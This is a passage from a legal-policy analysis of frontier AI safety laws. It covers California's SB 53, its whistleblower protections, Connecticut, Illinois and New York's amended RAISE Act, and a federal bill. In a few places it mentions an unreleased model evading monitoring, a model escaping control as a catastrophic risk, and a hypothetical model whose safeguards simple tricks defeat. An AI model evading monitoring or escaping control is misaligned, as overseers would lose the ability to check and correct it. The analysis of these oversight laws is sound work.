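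The 30-day rule requires no advance notice, and nobody has to approve the justification. A company could relax a threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that the old threshold would have blocked, and explain the change four weeks later. The statute doesn't specify whether the old threshold still binds the company in the meantime. But the company would have to publish a transparency report on Tuesday, and would risk a penalty if that report misled readers about which rules it had followed.

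### Transparency reports

A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The content depends on the developer's size:

| Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers add summaries of |
|---|---|
| Its website and a way for people to contact it | Its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework |
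| The model's release date | The results of those assessments |
| The languages and types of output the model supports | How far third-party evaluators were involved |
| Intended uses, and general restrictions on use | Other steps it took to fulfill its framework |

The shorter report contains almost nothing about the model's dangers. If a startup below the revenue threshold released a model as capable as any in the world, it would have to publish little more than the information on a typical product page.

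The law lets a developer put the information in a system card or model card, so companies that already published good cards had little to change. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in Tech Brew's *What California's landmark AI law means for US tech regulation* (2025) that a requirement was better than nothing, but that the bar was "still quite low". She did not expect the law to change much about how AI companies operate. Its larger effect may come later, because companies that published cards by choice can no longer stop, and those that published late or not at all must now publish the information on time.

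SB 53 also defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing it mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it does not count. A "preview" open to the public is therefore a deployment. Publishing a model card weeks after such a release, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be too late for a frontier model.

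Companies update their models continually, but California's law requires a new report only when a modification is substantial. The law does not define "substantial" and instead requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides which modifications qualify. A company could choose a test that few of its updates would meet, but outsiders could at least read the test in advance and check whether the company applied it.

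Large developers have to publish only summaries of the assessments they carried out under their own frameworks. If a framework commits the developer to few tests, the report can be short and still complete. A model that a company uses internally but never releases needs no transparency report, so the law requires large developers to send Cal OES separate summaries of the risks from internal use.

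### False statements and redactions

The law also bars all frontier developers, large or small, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they carry out and comply with their frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents that the law requires, so it could apply to a blog post, an interview or testimony to a legislature.

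A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company states that its model cannot help anyone build a nerve agent. If the company ran the best available tests and a later method proves the claim wrong, it has a strong defense. If its chief executive sincerely believed the claim but nobody had run a test, the company acted in good faith but the claim was hardly reasonable. The exception makes sense in a field where honest experts often misjudge what a model can do. Without it, a company's lawyers might advise it to publish as little as possible about its uncertainty.

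A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. For example, a developer might explain that it cut the details of a test because they would help someone repeat the experiment.

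The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups argued that the law should not require such information at all, rather than make companies justify each redaction. Without the requirement, though, a reader could not tell a company that withheld a test result from one that never ran the test. A more serious weakness is that nobody routinely reviews redactions. Companies decide for themselves what counts as a trade secret, and SB 53 does not repeat the power that SB 1047 would have given the attorney general to demand unredacted records. But the five-year rule means the evidence should still exist if the attorney general investigates.

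### Penalties

A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies if the developer fails to publish or send a required document in compliant form, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, not competitors, customers or advocacy groups.

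SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk or skips its transparency report breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it.

The penalty is capped at $1 million per violation and must reflect severity, so a company is unlikely to pay that much for a "paperwork error", as the trade groups complained it might. There is more reason to worry that the penalty is too small. The maximum for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company subject to it, and a few weeks' lead over a rival could be worth far more. The total depends heavily on how courts count violations, which the statute leaves open. A company that skipped one promised test on each of five models might have committed one violation or five.

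The clause also provides only for financial penalties, so the attorney general must use older laws to seek a court order that makes a company change its conduct. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the summer's hack, using the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and alleged that the company's safety promises were deceptive. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe as much as a single maximum penalty under SB 53. The suit also asks the court to order changes at OpenAI and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct.

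### How a company's own promises become binding

SB 53's most important provision requires a large frontier developer to "comply with" its own framework. Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that the law doesn't specify the standards or methods, but a company has to follow the ones it lays out. If a framework includes the kind of promise that companies made voluntarily in Seoul, breaking that promise is now illegal in California.

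Suppose a company's framework promises that outside biologists will test every new model before release, but the company falls behind schedule and releases one without the test. It has broken the law even if the model turns out to be harmless. The attorney general has to prove what the company promised and what it did, but not that the model was dangerous or how safe it should have been. Under SB 53, a court can settle the question using emails and test records, whereas under SB 1047 it would have had to decide whether a risk was unreasonable.

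The drawback is that companies have an incentive to be vague, because a promise to "consider appropriate evaluations" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to run a specific test by a specific date. Even for fairly precise promises, what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that grades the companies' documents.

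The best reply, also in that study, is that outsiders can score the public frameworks against the same criteria and see whether a company's practices improve or get worse from one version to the next. Investors can use the scores to judge a company's risk exposure, businesses that build on a model can see what liabilities they might inherit, and regulators can find gaps that call for new rules. A company can still write a vague framework, but it can't hide the vagueness, especially if its competitors' frameworks are specific. If it weakens a specific framework, the 30-day rule requires it to publish a reason.

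The reply is more persuasive about detection than about consequences. A company under pressure to release its next model may not care much about a bad grade from researchers. The attorney general has one possible way to penalize vagueness itself, because the penalty for failing to publish a "compliant document" should apply to a framework that doesn't really describe the company's approach to all ten matters. A sentence such as "we set thresholds where appropriate" arguably doesn't describe an approach. It is uncertain how much detail a court would demand, but companies have a good argument that the law requires very little, because the legislature chose not to prescribe standards.

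A company that expects to break a promise in its framework can also change the promise first. The company is bound only by its current promises, so it can drop one by publicly explaining the change, perhaps with some embarrassment. These promises are still stronger than the earlier voluntary ones, because a company can no longer quietly ignore them. In February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

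## 2024 to 2026: protection for employees who report dangers

A watchdog group could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had released the model. Outsiders have far less information when a company does not release a model. SB 53 requires no transparency report for such a model, and the company writes its own summaries of internal-use risk and sends them confidentially to Cal OES. If a company skips a promised test, or finds that an unreleased model is evading monitoring, the employees who work on the model are the first to know.

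For this reason, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, treats the law's whistleblower rules as a way to enforce its transparency duties. An employee can warn the state before a release and direct investigators to relevant emails. But an employee who does this risks losing a job, valuable shares and a good reputation in a small industry, while other people get most of the benefit.

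### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, could keep nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares he had already earned) only if he signed a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which would bar him from criticizing the company. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The law had given him little help. Such an agreement can work without ever reaching a court, because people who sign it stay quiet and outsiders don't learn what they would have said.

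In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

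A legislature can respond by voiding the agreements, protecting reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking, or making more of the dangerous conduct illegal. SB 53 does some of each, on top of California's existing general whistleblower statute.

### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers employees in every industry. According to FindLaw's text of the section, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for reporting a suspected violation of any state or federal law or regulation. The protection covers reports to a government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, as well as testimony before a public body that is investigating.

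The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that someone broke the law, but doesn't have to be right. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal acts, employees whom the employer suspects of reporting, and family members of whistleblowers.

An employer that retaliates may have to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages, according to a notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations. It can also owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Since 2020, employees who win in court have been able to recover their attorney's fees, according to *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a guide to California employment law by the law firm Seyfarth.

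The section has two weaknesses for employees of AI companies. It covers reports of illegal conduct but not of danger, a gap the signatories complained about in 2024. It also doesn't stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, and an AI company could claim that much of what its safety staff know is a trade secret.

### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 added sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the Labor Code. They protect a covered employee, meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the text in AGORA, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the information reported shows either of two things:

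- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk;
- the developer has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports or false statements.

The employee can report the problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix it. The attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline also takes these reports. Unlike section 1102.5, the new section has no exception for trade secrets.

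SB 53's whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk slightly more broadly than the rest of the law. The definition applies to any foundation model that a frontier developer handles, not only to models above the 10^26 threshold. A safety researcher could therefore report a danger from a smaller model that needs no transparency report.

SB 53 also bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. A company could not, for example, use a confidentiality agreement to stop a safety researcher from going to the attorney general. The law would not have settled Kokotajlo's case, because he wanted to be free to warn the public, and SB 53 lets companies restrict what staff tell the press. It also does not mention former employees.

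Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights. It can either keep a notice posted in the workplace and give new and remote staff an equivalent notice, or send each covered employee a written notice once a year and make sure they acknowledge it.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The quarterly rule prevents managers from hiding a warning from the board. Directors who have seen a warning in writing will also find it hard to deny that they knew about the problem.

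LawAI doubts that the channel will keep employees anonymous. Only a few people may know enough to make a given report, and nothing in SB 53 explicitly forbids the company from trying to identify the author. The company could also have its own lawyers run the process, and they owe their loyalty to the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation case under the new section. An employee who reports an honest but poorly founded worry and is then identified could therefore lose their job and have no claim under that section.

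### How a dismissal case would work

Employers rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to her concerns. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues comment that almost no one can prove that such a firing was retaliation. The outcome of such a case therefore depends heavily on what each side has to prove.

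In an invented example, Priya tests whether her company's models can break into computer networks. The company promises in its framework to run this test before any extensive internal use of a new model. In March she learns that hundreds of engineers have been using a new model for weeks, finds no sign of the test, and tells the attorney general. Her manager finds out about her report. In April the company fires her for copying confidential files to her own laptop, which she had done.

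1. Priya first has to show that SB 53 protects her report. Her job makes her a covered employee, the attorney general is a permitted recipient, and skipping a promised test violates SB 53. If it turns out that another team had run the test, she still has protection as long as her belief was reasonable.
2. She then has to show that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The standard is a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. The report need not have been the main reason. The timing helps her, and a message in which her manager complains about the report would help more.
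3. If she succeeds, the burden moves to the company. It must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. Its best evidence would be that it had fired other engineers for copying files, or had started investigating her before she made the report. If the others got only a warning, the company will probably lose.

Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company would have fired Priya anyway. The company would win on this point under the ordinary civil standard. The clear and convincing evidence standard has no exact percentage, but it requires much more than 60 percent, so Priya wins.

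Under the approach the US Supreme Court set out in 1973, an employer only has to offer a legitimate reason for its action, and the employee must then prove that the reason was a pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that this approach does not apply to claims under section 1102.5, as Seyfarth reports. Those claims follow section 1102.6, which puts the heavier burden on the employer. SB 53 copies that rule into its own section, so it also helps employees who report a danger that involves no violation.

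A lawsuit can take years, so SB 53 lets Priya ask for a temporary court order in the meantime, such as one giving her job back. She must show reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the section. The judge must consider whether her dismissal will deter colleagues from reporting. The order stays in force if the company appeals.

The remedies Priya could win are less certain. SB 53 provides for attorney's fees but doesn't list back pay or damages, and Luskin (2025) expects this omission to cause more litigation in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Priya could avoid the problem by also suing under section 1102.5 because she reported a violation, but a colleague who had reported only a danger could not. LawAI reads SB 53 as giving that colleague the Labor Code's usual remedies, but no court has settled the point.

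The penalty for retaliation remains $10,000, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue. The penalty for skipping the test can be up to $1 million, a hundred times the penalty for firing the employee who reported it. A lawsuit by the employee is a better deterrent, since the employee can win damages and obtain the company's internal emails.

### The gaps

Critics agree on four main gaps in SB 53's protections, though some are narrower than they first look.

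AI companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, but the legislature dropped contractors from SB 53 before passing it, and section 1102.5 doesn't protect them either. The firms that supply outside evaluations also get no protection. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but a tester on a three-week assignment would have little chance.

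It is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee. The term could include only the team that handles catastrophic risk, or it could extend to anyone who works on information security, because the Labor Code counts some thefts of model weights as critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming can't be sure of protection. The law already screens out badly informed reports by requiring any employee who makes one to have reasonable cause, which weakens the one argument for limiting protection to safety staff, that they can judge the risks best.

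SB 53 does not expressly protect employees who disclose a danger to the press or the public, even if the danger is imminent. Public disclosure can be risky, since a leaked description of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help an attacker, while officials can keep it secret. But reporting to officials may not lead to any action. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when a company is dangerous but has broken no law, and that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. An employee could make every report that SB 53 protects, see no result, and have no protected next step. It is also unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority" under SB 53, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law against corporate fraud, explicitly protects disclosures to members of Congress.

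**Dangers below the catastrophic threshold.** The definition of catastrophic risk also limits which reports of danger are protected, so a danger that might kill 49 people doesn't qualify. The executive OpenAI fired in January 2026 had raised child-safety concerns, which would rarely meet the threshold.

An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a risk meets these conditions. Luskin therefore overstates the problem in arguing that the law is nearly unusable because a whistleblower would have to show that a risk was foreseeable, material and above the threshold. The threshold could still discourage people from reporting. A researcher who finds that a model gives useful advice about a toxin can reasonably believe the model is dangerous, but has no good way to tell whether the likely number of casualties is 30 or 300.

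Section 1102.5 fills part of these gaps. It protects any employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 created many new violations to report. Someone in marketing can report that a company blog post misstates the results of a safety test, and an engineer can report that the company hid a critical safety incident or broke its own framework. Neither has to estimate how many people could die, and both can report to any government agency, including Cal OES. SB 53 expressly preserves these rights for employees it does not cover.

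This protection depends on how clearly the company writes its framework. If a promise is too vague to break, there is no violation to report, and an employee outside the safety team has to rely on any other laws that apply.

### Connecticut, Illinois and New York

Connecticut enacted its law on May 27, 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law*. Most of Public Act 26-15 concerns matters such as companion chatbots and the use of AI in employment decisions. Its section on frontier developers contains only whistleblower rules, with no duty to publish a framework or report incidents. The Illinois Act, signed in July, follows SB 53 much more closely. The main differences lie in the details:

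| | SB 53 | Connecticut | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | October 1, 2026, with the internal channel due by January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| What a covered employee can report | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of SB 53 | Catastrophic danger | Catastrophic danger, or a violation of the Act |
| Outside recipients named | Attorney general, federal authority | None | Attorney general, federal authority, state emergency management agency |
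| Does a model's escape from control count as a catastrophic risk in itself? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Updates to the person who reported | Monthly | "Reasonable" | Monthly |
| Heavier burden of proof on the employer | Yes | Not in this section | Not in this section |
| Penalty for retaliation | Up to $10,000, under the general law | Up to $1,000 | None in the Act itself |

The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) summarizes the section as a ban on punishing whistleblowers. The enacted wording in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) is narrower. It prohibits a developer from making or enforcing a rule, policy or contract that allows managers to retaliate. A company that fired a researcher without relying on any such policy could argue that it had not broken the section. A court might well reject that argument, given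 the legislature's evident purpose, but SB 53 avoids the problem by banning retaliation directly.

Connecticut's law also doesn't specify to whom a covered employee may report a danger. That could help an employee who went to a newspaper, or it could lead to a dispute over what "reported" means, even for an employee who went to the attorney general. Only the attorney general can use the section's enforcement clause, which allows court orders as well as the $1,000 penalty, so a fired employee would have to sue under another law.

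The strongest protection in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a short amendment at the end that changes the state's general Whistleblower Act. It bars employers from retaliating against any employee who in good faith discloses, or threatens to disclose, a violation of the new law. The act also copies most of SB 53's rules for covered employees but leaves out those on the burden of proof, attorney's fees and temporary court orders. The act's list of penalties omits retaliation, and it creates no right for individuals to sue.

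The amendment doesn't specify who must receive a report, whereas the first three clauses of the same section specify public bodies, government agencies or supervisors. An employee who told a reporter that a company had broken its framework would therefore have at least an argument for protection, which they wouldn't have under SB 53. The Whistleblower Act already protected any employee who told a government agency about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. An Illinois engineer outside the safety team is therefore better off under the general law than a similar engineer in California.

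The Illinois Act has a drafting error that could matter to whistleblowers. It exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, but refers to them as reports made under section 30, which does not concern employees. The whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, but a worried employee may not want to rely on that.

New York's general labor law is also broader than California's. LawAI notes that the New York law protects contractors as well as employees, and covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even when no one has broken the law. A threat of significant harm to one person can qualify as such a danger.

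An employee's rights therefore depend on which state's law governs the job. If two members of the same safety team, one in San Francisco and one in New York, reported the same danger to the same official, and it threatened ten lives but involved no violation of law, only the New York employee would have clear protection.

### The federal bill

A federal law could remove these differences. On May 15, 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a security vulnerability or an "AI violation". According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), violations would include breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. The person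 reporting would need only a reasonable belief that the vulnerability or violation existed.

The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, so it would close most of the gaps in SB 53. Luskin adds that it spells out full remedies and would void agreements forcing employees into private arbitration, which SB 53 permits.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent before the Senate's recess. This procedure is fast, but a single objection stops a bill. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reported that senators from both parties blocked many bills that week. Grassley's bill was still pending on November 5.

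Whistleblower protection also appeared in the Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members released in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The draft would also have blocked state rules on AI development for three years. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the two members then split it into separate bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September.

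### The resignations and firings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. One of his posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried about what competition would lead companies to do.

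SB 53 offers little protection to someone in Coxon's position. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he may not have been a covered employee. He also alleged no violation and gave his warning to the public. Section 1102.5 would not have covered that warning either.

David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards. He had led the writing of its safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow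 down.

Few people were better placed than Robinson to know whether OpenAI's transparency reports were accurate, and he could well have qualified as a covered employee. But he mainly blamed the company's culture. Overconfidence and haste do not violate SB 53 unless they lead a company to depart from its own framework or mislead the public, and a general complaint about them may not describe a "specific and substantial danger".

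The firing of three OpenAI safety researchers at about the same time is closer to the situation the law addresses. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang said OpenAI had removed them for putting safety before its corporate interests. OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In its full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns and mentioned a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described.

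Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks and that investigated the summer's hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

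Even if the researchers are right about why OpenAI fired them, SB 53 might not help them. METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company, so the law doesn't protect what an employee tells it. Korbak may have a stronger argument. He wrote that he had spent months raising concerns that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think, and that he believed this was the real reason he was fired. The law would protect those reports if he made them to a manager and had reasonable cause to believe that they revealed a catastrophic danger or a violation.

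He would then have to show that the reports contributed to his firing, and OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway for mishandling information. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell how strong its case would be.

News coverage of the five departures mentions no report to the attorney general, no use of OpenAI's or Anthropic's anonymous channel, and no retaliation claim under SB 53. This is weak evidence that nobody used these options, because the internal channels are anonymous and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports to the state from public-records requests. The first official information should come from the attorney general's anonymized yearly summary of reports to the state, which the law requires from January 2027.

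## December 2025 to March 2026: New York's law and its rewriting

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, on December 19, 2025, after legislative leaders had agreed to replace most of it. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The first version barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. The replacement closely follows California's SB 53 but adds an office with the power to write rules, which California lacks. Neither version protects whistleblowers, so employees in New York rely on the state's general labor law.

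### The bill the legislature passed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill, which passed in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* supports the sponsors' case by noting that people had already used American models for surveillance in China and scams in Cambodia, and that OpenAI had warned its models might soon help novices make biological threats. Only the biological threat is clearly the kind of danger the bill addressed.

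The text that passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, regardless of revenue. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. A smaller model also counted if the developer had spent more than $5 million making it by distillation, which means using a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

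The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention. Before deploying a frontier model, a developer had to:

- write a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and show state officials a nearly complete version on request;
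- record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not deploy the model. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as developing or testing it. The ban could therefore have applied to a developer that used a dangerous model internally but never released it.

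Suppose a company's tests show that a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that simple tricks often defeat its safeguards. SB 53 allows the company to release the model if it reports the results honestly and its own framework permits the release. New York's bill would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop the release. Its maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. California's SB 1047 would have set about the same maximums for a model that cost $100 million to train.

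The bill as passed did not require an outside audit, although some published summaries say it did. The first draft, which the New York State Senate published under the same title in March 2025, required a yearly compliance audit and a public version of the auditor's report. It also protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. Legislators removed both provisions before the bill passed. The law firm Cooley's guide to the changes, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, wrongly lists both as parts of the law Hochul signed in December.

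### How Hochul changed it

Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she approved the bill on condition that the legislature pass a set of agreed amendments. These chapter amendments, as they are known in New York, let a governor sign a bill first and have the legislature correct it in its next session.

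Legislators introduced the amendments on January 6, 2026, and the second chamber passed them on March 11, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The December version was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, about a week before Hochul signed the amendments, so on a literal reading that stricter version was briefly in force.

The amended act, which the New York State Senate publishes as bill S8828, repeals the original rules and substitutes new ones:

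| | Signed in December 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates |
| Distilled models | Covered if they cost over $5 million | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No rule |
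| Safeguards | Appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Chosen by the company, which must follow its own framework |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No specific duty, but large developers publish summaries of results |
| Officials' access to the safety plan | Nearly complete version on request | No right to see redacted passages |
| Threshold for harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident |
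| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | Available | Not mentioned |
| Outside audit | None | None |

The last two rows are easy to get wrong. A chart in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) lists court orders among the amended act's remedies, but section 1427 provides only for penalties. The act preserves remedies under other laws, so New York's attorney general could still seek a court order under an older statute, as California's attorney general did against OpenAI.

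The amendments also added some duties. Developers must now publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The December version placed no duties on developers that had spent less than $100 million, but the new one requires every frontier developer to publish the basic report and disclose serious incidents. The $1 million and $3 million penalties apply only to large developers.

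Hochul had a point that the original bill was not specific enough. It did not define an "unreasonable" risk or "appropriate" safeguards, and opponents of SB 1047 had made the same complaint about that bill. The amendments mostly solved the problem by deleting the standard. The new text is more specific about what a company must write in its framework, but it lets the company decide how safe its models must be.

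### What New York adds to the California model

The act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade, so it already knows how to handle confidential reports from companies after a breach. The original bill would have sent incident reports to the attorney general and the homeland security division.

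The office can adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act. It can also consider requiring more disclosure, and the act lists extra information after an incident as one example. The act lets a company correct an early incident report but does not require it to. The office could, for instance, require a second report a month later that explains the cause. California would probably need a new law to require this, because SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power.

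The office cannot change the compute or revenue threshold, because the legislature wrote both into the act. A court would probably not let the office bring back the ban on dangerous releases either, since the legislature deleted that ban and the office's extra power concerns only information.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten matters. New York's act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference, or may suggest that companies should describe what they actually do. The phrase "in detail" matters more, because the attorney general could cite it to argue that a vague framework violates the act. The office could strengthen that argument by defining in its rules how much detail is enough.

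**Ownership statements.** A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement gives the company's business names, its main address and New York offices, and three people officials can contact. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 percent or more, and will often have none. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

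Registration differs from a license in that the act does not let the office refuse a company because its models are dangerous. The main value of registration may be the list of registered companies that the office must publish. If a company wrongly decides that the act doesn't cover it, anyone can see that it is missing from the list and ask why.

After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. That adds up to $365,000 a year, less than a thousandth of the revenue of any company that has to register. The attorney general might be able to seek far more, because the act's $1 million penalty applies to any failure to send a required document.

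Large developers must pay the full cost of administering the act, so the office does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the codified section, calls for "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify what they are proportional to. If the office cost $6 million a year and six companies registered, equal shares would be $1 million each. Shares based on revenue would put most of the bill on the largest technology companies.

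New York requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If a company's engineers have that much evidence by noon on Monday, the report is due by noon on Thursday, even if the company's lawyers are still debating whether the event qualifies. California allows 15 days from discovery. Both states require a company to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

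A short deadline gives officials a chance to warn others during an attack. It also leads to mistakes in reports, since companies often misunderstand an incident in its first days. The deadline applies only to events that meet the act's narrow definition of an incident, which is close to California's.

New York's act sets higher maximum penalties for repeat violations: $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. The amount depends on severity, and a first violation can bring a fine below $1 million, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the fines as "starting at" that figure. A company that committed five violations could owe up to $13 million in New York and $5 million in California.

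The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which should include those behind any popular chatbot. It exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium, and academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

### Whether New York should have matched California

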